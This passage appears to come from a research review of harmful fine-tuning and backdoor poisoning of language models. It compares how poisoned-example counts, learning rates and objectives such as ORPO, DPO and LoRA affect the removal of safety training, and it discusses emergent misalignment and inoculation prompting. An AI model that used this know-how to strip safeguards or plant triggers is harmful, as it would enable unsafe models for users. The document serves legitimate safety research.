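MisQA and Shadow Alignment consist entirely of harmful examples. In practice, harmful examples may also be mixed into a much larger ordinary dataset, accidentally or deliberately. People often describe this contamination as a percentage, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that the absolute number is a better guide.

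One research team studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. In their main fine-tuning experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and "poisoned" examples, which paired harmful questions containing the trigger with full answers. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful questions with the trigger that the model answered, depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect.

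GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. In one version of the experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results. If $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset, the attack success rate is roughly

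$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

The success rate stays the same as $n$ grows only if $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ stays constant. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies $\ln n$ by 5/3, so $\beta$ must rise by $\ln(5/3)/(-\ln 0.86)$, or about 3.4. An attacker would therefore need only three or four more poisoned examples for a dataset a hundred times as large. The researchers warn that slightly different data could lead to a different formula, so the weak dependence on $n$ is more reliable than the exact figure.

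Whether this applies to harmful fine-tuning without a trigger depends on what the other examples teach. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 100 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of refusals. The rate of the most harmful answers fell from 91.8% with no refusals to 72.1% with 10, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100.

Souly and colleagues' datasets contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, and the attack still worked. The trigger probably explains the difference, because a model can learn to answer when the trigger is present and to refuse when it is absent. Qi and colleagues also added a trigger to the 100 harmful examples and trained the model on them and 100 refusals. The harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the trigger and 4.2% without it. The claim that only the number of harmful examples matters is therefore safest when the rest of the data has nothing to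 do with refusing harmful requests.

The order of the examples also matters, so two datasets with the same contents can produce very different models. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of training, enough clean training afterwards brought the attack success rate down to almost zero.

Later work gives some support to Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, and also shows where it doesn't hold. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an attack that makes a model reveal its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of nearly word-for-word leaks stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% on one model and between 6.0% and 6.3% on another as the dataset grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000. This is consistent with the finding, though a fourfold increase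 is a much easier test than a hundredfold one.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested larger datasets, using poisoned data meant to make a model answer someone called Michael in German. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example, which happens when the dataset exceeds 64,000 examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect survived adding up to 400,000 clean ones. Dilution seems to matter most when there are only just enough poisoned examples to produce the effect. As the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset rose, the effect first grew and then shrank, which a rule based only on the number or percentage of poisoned examples would not predict.

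The number of updates may help explain such results. In a separate pre-training experiment, Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed into a few batches. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples in one batch contribute to a single update, but if they are spread over fifty batches, they contribute to fifty updates.

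The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, also affects how many harmful examples are needed. When Souly and colleagues raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in models trained on all their weights. None of 36 models reached 60% attack success at one learning rate, while 16 of 36 did at twice that rate. In one group of runs at the lower rate, doubling the poisoned examples from 50 to 100 still left every model below 60%.

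Learning rate affects how to read the curves for the six methods. Zhang and colleagues gave ORPO a learning rate about one-seventh of LoRA's, so ORPO might need fewer examples if the rates were equal. AdaLoRA had the same learning rate as LoRA, but its score still climbed more slowly.

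## How much does the method matter when the data stay the same?

A model fine-tuned on MisQA can stay about as safe as it was or give unsafe answers to three-quarters of the test questions, depending on the method. Much of that range comes from two weak methods, IA3 and DPO, and from one model, Gemma 2, which changed little under nearly every method except ORPO and full-parameter training. On Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4, the most damaging methods led to similar rates of unsafe answers.

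### The scores on MisQA

The table shows the unsafety scores that Zhang and colleagues report for the six adapter methods and for full-parameter SFT.

| Model | Before | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO | Full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
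| GLM-4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Average without Gemma 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The averages for the six adapter methods range from 0.36 for IA3 to 0.75 for ORPO. The models differ even more, with averages over the same six methods of 0.21 for Gemma 2, 0.56 for GLM-4, 0.65 for Llama 3.1 and 0.70 for Mistral.

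DPO's average of 0.42 conflicts with the text of the paper, where Zhang and colleagues place DPO in a second tier with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA that ranges from 0.48 to 0.59. The 0.42 is probably right. It gives the six methods an overall average of 0.53, close to the 0.52 in the text, while a DPO score of 0.48 would give 0.54. The researchers also write that DPO had limited effect on Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The 0.48 could be a slip, since it matches DPO's average without Gemma 2. At 0.42, DPO raised the average score by 0.13, which is closer to IA3's increase (0.07) than to AdaLoRA's (0.21).

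### Objective and parameters

The table allows a rough comparison of the two parts of a method, the objective and the choice of parameters.

IA3, LoRA and full-parameter SFT all use the SFT loss, but IA3 trains the fewest parameters and LoRA trains fewer than 1% as many as full training. On all four models, the score rises from IA3 to LoRA and again to full training. The rise from LoRA to full training is about 0.01 or less on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, 0.05 on GLM-4 and 0.42 on Gemma 2. So LoRA seems to be nearly as effective as full training on most of these models, but not on Gemma 2, the most resistant one.

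LoRA, DPO and ORPO train adapters of the same rank with different losses, and their averages are 0.59, 0.42 and 0.75 respectively. Changing the loss moves the average by up to 0.34, and changing the trained parameters moves it by up to 0.35. On these figures, neither the loss nor the choice of trained parameters clearly matters more.

Smaller design choices can matter too, though not consistently. AdaLoRA, which spreads its adapter parameters unevenly, scored slightly higher than LoRA on Llama 3.1 but 0.26 lower on GLM-4. QLoRA, which compresses the frozen model, also scored lower than LoRA on GLM-4 but slightly higher on Gemma 2. With one training run for each combination, it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences would recur.

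### How much of the variation comes from the method?

A two-way analysis of variance gives a rough division between model and method. It starts from the 24 scores for the six adapter methods, which have a mean of 0.53. Each score lies some distance above or below that mean, and the sum of the squared distances measures the total variation. Let $s_{mf}$ be the score of model $m$ after training with method $f$, and let a bar mark an average. Then

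$$\sum_{m,f}(s_{mf}-\bar s)^2 = 6\sum_m(\bar s_m-\bar s)^2 + 4\sum_f(\bar s_f-\bar s)^2 + R.$$

The total on the left is 1.59. The first term on the right, the variation predictable from knowing only the model, is 0.87, or 55% of the total. The second term, the variation predictable from knowing only the method, is 0.39, or 24%.

The remainder $R$ is 0.33, or 21%, and comes from particular combinations of model and method. For example, Gemma 2's average is 0.32 below the mean and ORPO's is 0.23 above it. If the two effects added up, ORPO would score 0.44 on Gemma 2. It scored 0.80, and that one run accounts for 39% of $R$. The remainder also contains random variation between training runs, which can't be measured with only one run per combination.

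The model accounts for twice as much of the variation in final scores as the method, but largely because the models differed in safety before training. Mistral, for example, scored high mostly because it was already unsafe. Subtracting each model's original score gives the damage that training did. This leaves the method's term and $R$ unchanged but reduces the model's term from 0.87 to 0.09. The method then accounts for 48% of the variation in damage, the combination of method and model for 41%, and the model for 11%.

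Leaving out Gemma 2 also changes these shares. For the final scores of the other three models, the method accounts for 70% of the variation, the model for 18% and the combination of the two for 12%. The 70% depends on which methods are compared. The six methods' average scores on those three models range from 0.47 to 0.76, but only from 0.66 to 0.76 without IA3 and DPO. A researcher who compared only popular, effective methods would therefore conclude that the choice hardly matters, whereas including several weak methods would make it seem to matter a lot.

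The model's effect on harmfulness may also come partly from data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some models resist harmful fine-tuning more than others because their developers used different datasets for safety training. They couldn't check this because the developers have not published those datasets.

### ORPO's lead depends on Gemma 2

Zhang and colleagues call ORPO the most effective method, and its average score is 0.16 higher than LoRA's. The whole lead comes from Gemma 2, where ORPO scored 0.71 higher. It scored 0.02 higher on Llama 3.1, 0.01 lower on Mistral and 0.06 lower on GLM-4. Without Gemma 2, the averages are 0.78 for full SFT, 0.76 for LoRA and 0.74 for ORPO. The researchers note in an appendix that LoRA and QLoRA perform about as well as ORPO when Gemma 2 is left out.

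Full SFT has the highest score on Mistral and GLM-4, and AdaLoRA has the highest on Llama 3.1, so ORPO is not first on any of those three models. AdaLoRA's lead over ORPO on Llama 3.1 is three questions out of 1,900. Such rankings mean very little, because a score near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.01 from the choice of test questions alone, and repeating the training would add more variation.

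The result on Gemma 2 is much too large to dismiss in this way. It also recurred when the researchers trained on a different dataset, Shadow Alignment, where ORPO was the only one of the six methods that did much damage to Gemma 2.

Zhang and colleagues ran full-parameter SFT to test whether ORPO's success came from its objective or from the number of parameters it trained. ORPO averaged 0.75 and full SFT averaged 0.71, even though ORPO trained under 1% as many parameters. They conclude that training more parameters is not enough to overcome strong safeguards and that ORPO's objective is the key factor.

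On Gemma 2, ORPO's objective seems to have increased unsafe answers more than training all the weights did, but both had a large effect. The model gave 41 unsafe answers before any harmful training, 169 after LoRA, 975 after full SFT and 1,512 after ORPO. LoRA and full SFT use the same loss, so the increase between them came from training more weights. That increase was 60% as large as the one from LoRA to ORPO. On GLM-4, full SFT beat ORPO by 0.11. No experiment used ORPO to train all the weights, which would have shown whether the two effects add up.

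The evidence is stronger that ORPO preserves more of a model's ordinary ability than LoRA does. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on factual questions, school mathematics, reading comprehension and common sense, and averaged the results into a utility score from 0 to 100. On the three models where LoRA and ORPO did similar damage to safety, the average utility score was 73.7 before training, 72.7 after ORPO and 66.5 after LoRA.

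They attribute LoRA's decline mainly to Llama 3.1, which became worse at following the required answer format. On the reading test, 22% of its answers broke the format and counted as errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4 lost 8.7 points with LoRA, as many as Llama 3.1. A model that no longer follows instructions reliably is less useful to an attacker, so two methods with the same unsafety score may not produce equally dangerous models.

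### Why ORPO works on Gemma 2 and DPO does not

DPO and ORPO both train on pairs of answers, but Gemma 2 scored 0.23 after DPO and 0.80 after ORPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT term in ORPO's loss. Harmful training data typically pair varied harmful answers with refusals that follow a template. In their account, ORPO's preference term makes the refusals less likely, while its SFT term trains the model to write the harmful answers instead. DPO can also make the refusals less likely, but it has no SFT term.

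The DPO loss supports this account, because its push on the model weakens as soon as refusals become less likely. If $\Delta = s(y_c) - s(y_r)$ is the gap between DPO's two shifts, the strength of the push to widen it is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta}\right| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

With $\beta$ set to 1, the training push on an example falls from 0.5 to 0.06, a drop of 88%, if the refusal becomes sixteen times less likely and the harmful answer becomes no more likely. A templated refusal makes this shortcut easy, because lowering the probability of one stock phrase widens the gap between the two responses on many examples at once.

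The scores on Gemma 2 also fit the explanation. The SFT loss with LoRA raised its score by 0.07, DPO raised it by 0.20, and ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference term, raised it by 0.77. On the other three models, though, DPO did much less damage than LoRA. The difference makes some sense if suppressing refusals is the main obstacle on a model that refuses almost everything, and learning to answer matters more on models whose refusals are already weaker.

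For more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues extended their logit lens test to three harmfully trained versions of Gemma 2, using the same question about how to hurt someone. The original model produced words of apology from layer 27 to layer 42, and the LoRA version did much the same. In the DPO version, more hesitant words such as "not" and "sure" replaced the apology. In the ORPO version, words related to the harmful act appeared from layer 30. The researchers interpret this as evidence that ORPO completely overwrites the model's safety mechanism, while DPO only weakens the refusal.

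One question can't support such a general conclusion. The DPO version gave unsafe answers to 429 of the 1,900 test questions, so its hesitation on this question can't be typical of all of them. The ORPO version did not give unsafe answers to 388 questions, and the lens might show surviving refusals on those. The researchers applied the lens to all four models and all the methods, but only with this one question.

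A more basic limitation of the lens is that, in the last layers of a network, it comes close to reading off the word the model is about to produce. Words of apology will therefore appear there if the model is about to refuse, and words about the topic if it is about to comply. The results show that the change reaches back to around layer 30, but not whether ORPO erased the mechanism behind the refusals or left it in place and overrode it. They also can't show which term of the loss was responsible, because every version differs from the others in more than one respect.

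The explanation also doesn't account for some results. The SFT loss alone was enough to break the other three models, and it took Gemma 2 to 0.51 when all the weights were trained. So a preference term may make Gemma 2's refusals much easier to break, but it isn't necessary.

A direct test would train Gemma 2 with ORPO several times, lowering the weight $\lambda$ of the preference term in steps and keeping every other setting fixed. When $\lambda$ reaches zero, only plain SFT is left. If the preference term causes the difference, the score should fall from 0.80 towards LoRA's 0.09. If the score stays high, some other difference between the ORPO and LoRA runs must be the cause. To test the explanation for DPO, one could train Gemma 2 on the harmful answers before applying DPO. If DPO fails only because it never teaches the model to answer, that first stage should make up much of the difference.

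### Default settings and learning rates

The learning rate is a good candidate for such a difference. Zhang and colleagues used the default settings of two software libraries, one for the SFT methods and one for DPO and ORPO, and the learning rate for DPO and ORPO was about one-seventh of the rate for the SFT methods. The learning rate is separate from the objective and the choice of parameters, but it changed along with them. A low score for DPO or IA3 may therefore be due only to settings that didn't suit the method.

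Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the learning rate directly in *DataRx*. They used LoRA to train three safety-trained models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation. They trained each model on each task at two learning rates, one ten times the other, and measured how much the model's attack success rate rose. It rose substantially more at the higher learning rate for all three models and on most of the tasks.

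The higher of the two rates is the one the SFT methods used in the six-method comparison, and the lower is slightly below the one used for DPO and ORPO. If the learning rate has a similar effect in harmful fine-tuning, DPO's low scores may be partly due to its low rate. ORPO's success on Gemma 2 would then be more impressive, because it came at a rate that tends to do less damage. The low rate might also help explain why ORPO preserved more of the models' ordinary ability than LoRA did.

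These inferences are tentative because the tasks in *DataRx* contained no harmful examples and all the training used the SFT loss. The same learning rate could have a different effect with another loss, whose gradients may be larger or smaller. But the experiment shows that a tenfold change in one setting can noticeably change how much safety a model loses, even when the method and data stay the same.

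A developer who tuned only for accuracy would tend to choose the more damaging learning rate without meaning to, because the higher rate generally produced better accuracy on the tasks. The researchers suggest that an earlier study underestimated the danger of training on ordinary tasks because it used cautious learning rates and models with strong initial safeguards. The starting model also mattered in their own results. Mistral, which already complied with 65.5% of the requests in one harmful test set, became substantially less safe even at the lower rate.

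Gong and colleagues compared attacks on three older models and also found that training settings affected the success of harmful SFT, as did the dataset and the fine-tuning method. Good settings were easier to find with larger datasets. So ranking methods using only one combination of settings may be least reliable when the dataset is small, and MisQA, with 390 examples, is small by most standards.

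### What remains after tuning the settings

A fairer comparison would first look for good settings for each method. Hossain and colleagues did this with TamperBench, testing 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families against nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises some of the model's inputs in their internal numerical form. The researchers ran this attack with fixed settings because it took a lot of compute.

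The study ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, or 6,720 in total. An automatic search varied the learning rate, the length of training, the formatting of the conversations and, for attacks that used an adapter, the adapter's rank. From each group of 40, the study considered only trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and chose the one with the highest harmfulness score on a scale from 0 to 1.

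Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of one Qwen model was one whose score on the test of knowledge and reasoning had fallen from 59% to 18% after full-parameter training. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may no longer be able to give useful answers. A similar limit on the utility scores in the six-method comparison would rule out LoRA on Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, which lost about 11% each, but none of the ORPO runs, which lost at most about 5%.

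Six of the eight fine-tuning attacks train on harmful examples. The table shows the average harmfulness each of the six produced across the 21 models, after the search. Jailbreak-tuning adds special wording to the harmful training examples, and its three versions differ in the kind of wording.

| Attack | What it trains | Training examples | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Adapter | Harmful, with added wording | 0.84 |
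| Full-parameter fine-tuning | All weights | Harmful | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Adapter | Harmful | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Adapter | Harmful, with added wording | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | All weights | Harmful, in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Adapter | Harmful, with added wording | 0.76 |

Full-parameter training and LoRA on the same harmful examples produced averages only 0.01 apart. In the six-method comparison, full SFT averaged 0.12 more than LoRA across all four models, but only 0.02 more without Gemma 2. In both studies, the choice between an adapter and full training made little difference on most models.

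TamperBench's 21 models included no Gemma models, so it can't show whether LoRA would also break Gemma 2 with better settings. It does give some reason to expect so, because five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model with extra training meant to help it resist attacks, and the search still found an attack that brought each of them above 0.74. A model's resistance to one method at default settings is weak evidence that the method cannot work.

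The differences between models shrank too. Models with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defences averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 over the malicious attacks. The four models in the six-method comparison, which have seven to nine billion parameters, averaged between 0.21 and 0.70. The comparison is rough because the two ranges come from different models and measures, but it suggests that much of the 55% of variation attributed to the model could reflect how well the default settings suited each one.

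Taking the best of 40 trials also makes methods look more alike, because a method that works at almost any setting gets the same score as one that works at a single setting. The best trial is the right measure for a determined attacker with time to search. The choice of method matters much more for someone who runs a library's defaults once, and the original table is probably a better guide in that case.

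The wording of the training examples made a larger difference than the choice of which parameters to train. LoRA and the three versions of jailbreak-tuning all train adapters on examples from the same harmful collection, but their averages range from 0.76 to 0.84. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials on Llama 3.1 with 64 harmful examples and 70 with 3,000. The best harmfulness scores were about 0.63 with the smaller set and about 0.7 with the larger one. Letting the search choose among more optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, did not improve the scores. None of these differences is large, but once the settings were tuned, changing the data mattered somewhat more than training all the weights instead of an adapter.

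Every fine-tuning attack in TamperBench uses the SFT loss, so its hyperparameter search doesn't test other objectives, such as DPO or ORPO. With a higher learning rate, DPO might make the model much more harmful, or it might still suppress refusals without teaching the model to answer. The evidence that the objective matters still comes mainly from experiments with default settings, mostly on Gemma 2.

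### Objectives that need no harmful answers

Gong and colleagues compared a wider range of attacks, including some without fine-tuning. One changes the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, and another edits specific pieces of knowledge in the model's weights. SFT on harmful answers was the most powerful attack they tested.

They also designed a new training objective that needs no harmful answers. A language model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers, and a safety-trained model tends to represent harmful requests differently from ordinary ones. The objective trains the model to represent harmful requests more like ordinary ones, so that it answers them the same way. A second term in the objective keeps the model's representations of ordinary requests close to what they were, which protects its general ability.

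This attack made the models significantly more harmful, though less so than SFT did. Its training data contain harmful and ordinary requests but no answers to the harmful ones. SFT on that dataset could not teach a model to comply, because the model would have no harmful answers to imitate.

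## Can the method and the dataset be separated?

When Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer unsafe answers, ORPO did more damage on average than any other adapter method. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary tasks and used unsafe answers only as examples to avoid, and ORPO produced some of the lowest attack success rates of the six objectives. In both studies, the dataset determined the direction of the change, and the objective affected how strongly the model followed it.

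The method and the dataset can be separated only approximately. Methods differ in which parts of a dataset they use, and some add information that isn't in the dataset.

### The same examples with the labels swapped

The two studies differ in much besides the labels, including the training questions and the tests. Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the reversal on Llama 3.1. They trained the model with ORPO on MisQA to make it harmful, then repeated the training with the safe answers preferred. This restored safety better than training on either of two public safety datasets. The questions, answers and objective stayed the same, so the labels must have caused the reversal.

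With each round, the harmful stage produced a less harmful model than it had in the round before, and the repair stage left more harm behind, until both levelled off.

The data affected the strength of the change as well as its direction. One of the public datasets, a sample of 500 examples from hh-rlhf, lowered the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, although it has more examples than MisQA and the objective was again ORPO. However, MisQA had an advantage because it covered exactly the questions that the model had just learned to answer.

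The ranking of the objectives also depends on the data. DPO was weak at making models harmful but was the most effective method for repairing them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets. Safety datasets lack the templated refusals found in harmful datasets. Their answers vary more, and the preferred answer in each pair only has to be more benign than the other. The researchers argue that imitating these answers teaches a model their surface wording, while DPO teaches it the general preference for safety.

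DPO's advantage over ORPO may come from the variety of the safety datasets. Using DPO on MisQA with the labels swapped, where the safe answers are still mostly templated, could test this. If DPO lost its advantage there, the variety of the safety datasets would be the likely reason for it.

Even the label swap could count as a change of method. Each example has the same question and the same two answers in both stages, and the swap only reverses which answer the loss treats as preferred. It changes the data only if the preference labels count as part of the dataset.

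### Six objectives on ordinary tasks

Vennemeyer and colleagues set out to vary the objective and nothing else. Three of their six objectives were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The others were:

- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, so that the model learns to behave differently after each marker.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning, which adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of the original model.
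- Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to some training prompts that asks for bad behaviour.

The researchers trained adapters of the same rank, at the same learning rate, on four tasks: school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3.1, but they repeated the mathematics runs on two Gemma 2 models and two Qwen models. Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, between 25,000 and 800,000, which is 125 to 4,000 worked problems assuming 200 tokens per problem. To measure safety, they wrapped harmful requests in five jailbreak prompts and recorded the attack success rate.

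With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the objective made little difference, and the results clustered by model. At 200,000 tokens and above, the results differed by objective. The researchers report that attack success rose most steeply with SFT and DPO and was lowest with ORPO. By 400,000 tokens, the results had begun to cluster by objective. The researchers conclude that the objective becomes "a primary driver" of robustness as training grows.

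Other work also suggests that the amount of training matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. The misalignment appeared late, when the model had nearly learned the narrow task. Stopping training early prevented it and kept an average of 93% of the task performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that many claims about which data cause the most misalignment don't account for simple settings such as the learning rate. Comparing datasets or objectives at a single length of training can therefore miss a difference that would appear later.

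The paper's own averages give less support to the claim that the objective becomes the main driver. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1, in per cent, averaged over the five jailbreaks and all token budgets. The final row and column are simple means of the published figures.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 11.3 |
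| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| Mean | 9.3 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 11.1 |

The published figures have 95% confidence intervals of ±1.0 to ±1.9 points. On engineering, legal reasoning and cybersecurity, the intervals for all six objectives overlap. On mathematics, only four of the fifteen pairs of objectives have intervals that don't overlap, and three of those pairs include ORPO. A difference can be real even if the intervals overlap slightly, as may be true of ORPO and SFT on mathematics. On the other three tasks, no difference is large enough to suggest this.

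The averages include the small budgets, where the researchers found little difference between objectives, so they understate any gap that opens at larger budgets. But averaging can't explain why some objectives rank differently in the table than in the text. According to the text, KL-regularised training limits the growth in attack success, yet its average on mathematics is the highest, 3.0 points above SFT. If it had matched SFT at small budgets and had lower attack success at large ones, its average would be below SFT's. Inoculation prompting is also 1.6 points above SFT on mathematics, although according to the text it is level with SFT or below. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the paper's main graph of attack success against training length covers a single jailbreak, while the table covers all five.

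The choice of task made more difference than the choice of objective. The task means range from 9.3% to 12.1%, while the objective means range from 10.4% to 11.6%. In a two-way analysis of variance like the one for the six methods on MisQA, the task accounts for 65% of the variation and the objective for 7%. The other 28% comes from particular combinations of task and objective, and from chance. Most of the task's share comes from the low rates on mathematics. The objective would account for more of the variation at the largest budgets, but even twice its range would be smaller than the range between tasks. The researchers found that the results clustered by objective rather than by *model*, but this doesn't show that the objective matters more than the data.

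ORPO's attack success rate on mathematics may also be low because the model learned less of its task, and so changed less overall and kept more of its refusals. With 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems and had an attack success rate of 8.7%, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. Comparing the objectives at equal accuracy would be fairer than at an equal number of tokens.

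The researchers also tested for changes in personality by measuring agreement with narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic statements. Agreement rose clearly with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting at 400,000 tokens and above, but not with ORPO or KL-regularised training. So KL-regularised training was among the best objectives on this test and the worst on jailbreaks after mathematics training.

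### What each method receives

Methods rarely use all of the same text, even when researchers say they compared them on the same data. Suppose a dataset contains one harmful question, a full answer of 200 tokens and a refusal of 20 tokens. The three main objectives in harmful fine-tuning would use it as follows.

| Objective | What it receives | What lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The question and the full answer | Making the full answer more likely |
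| DPO | The question, both answers, and the reference model's probabilities for both | Favouring the full answer over the refusal more than the reference model does |
| ORPO | The question and both answers | Making the full answer more likely, and favouring it over the refusal |

Suppose a dataset pairs a 200-token harmful answer with a 20-token refusal. If the harmful answer is labeled as preferred, SFT trains only on its 200 tokens, while DPO and ORPO use all 220. If the researcher swaps the labels to make the model safer, DPO and ORPO still use all 220 tokens, but SFT uses only the 20-token refusal. SFT loses most of its training text even though the text in the dataset hasn't changed.

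DPO also receives something that isn't in the dataset, because the reference model's probabilities reflect the data from the developer's earlier safety training.

In *Objective Matters*, the training data for DPO and ORPO included unsafe answers, marked as rejected, and the data for SFT did not. ORPO's low attack success rate on mathematics could therefore come from its loss, from the unsafe answers, or from the two together. DPO's rate on mathematics was 9.1%, no better than SFT's 8.5%, so the unsafe answers were not enough by themselves, though they may still have been necessary for ORPO's result.

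It is also unclear what an unsafe answer to a school mathematics problem would be, and the paper gives no examples. Replacing the unsafe answers with harmless but incorrect ones would show how much ORPO's result depends on the answers being unsafe.

The fixed token budgets raise a similar problem. If rejected answers count towards the budget, DPO and ORPO train on fewer correct solutions than SFT does. If they don't count, DPO and ORPO process more text than SFT. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO learned mathematics slowly at small budgets because its loss is harder to optimise, but ORPO may instead have trained on fewer correct solutions.

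*Emergent Alignment* (2026) offers more evidence that rejected answers carry useful information. It describes a way to keep a model well behaved during fine-tuning by combining the SFT loss with a DPO loss on pairs of good and bad answers. The method failed with the SFT loss alone. But removing the DPO loss also removed the bad answers, so we can't tell from this failure which of the two mattered.

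Conditional fine-tuning could help separate the effect of the method from that of the dataset. It uses the ordinary SFT loss, but it can learn from both answers in a preference pair if one follows a "safe" marker and the other an "unsafe" marker. A researcher could train one model with conditional fine-tuning and another with ORPO on the same pairs. Any difference in harmfulness would then come from how the methods use the information rather than from how much information each receives.

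Holding the method fixed and changing only the data is easier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used 24 datasets covering three subject areas and four kinds of task, each in a well-behaved and a misbehaving version. The two versions have the same prompts and the same train-test split, and differ only in their responses.

Developers' own training stages are much harder to interpret. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured safety at successive training stages of OLMo 3, a family of models whose developer releases intermediate versions. The rate of unsafe answers rose after the DPO stage in both main versions. Each stage used new data as well as a new objective, so these results don't show whether DPO or its data caused the rise.

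### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers or the loss. The developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then omits the instruction when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training prompt also included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals fairly often but kept answering new questions in English.

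The technique also reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on three narrow datasets, including one of insecure code, and added an instruction that described the model as malicious. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved far less elsewhere.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This is plausible because the gradients of the SFT loss are largest on unlikely tokens. If the instruction makes those tokens likely, the gradients nearly disappear and the weights barely change.

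Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on four problems: code that cheats on its tests, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, excessive agreement with users, and toxic replies. The technique reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. The wording can matter a great deal, though. In one case, changing "behave" to "respond" made an instruction much less effective.

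Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts, so it is a change to the data if a method is defined as the objective plus the choice of trained parameters. Wichers and colleagues describe it as replacing each pair $(x, y)$ with $(x', y)$, where $x'$ is the prompt with the added instruction. Tan and colleagues also present it as a way to modify the data without changing the objective. But Vennemeyer and colleagues count it as one of six objectives applied to identical data. The same improvement in safety would be evidence for the importance of the data under the first classification and of the objective under the second.

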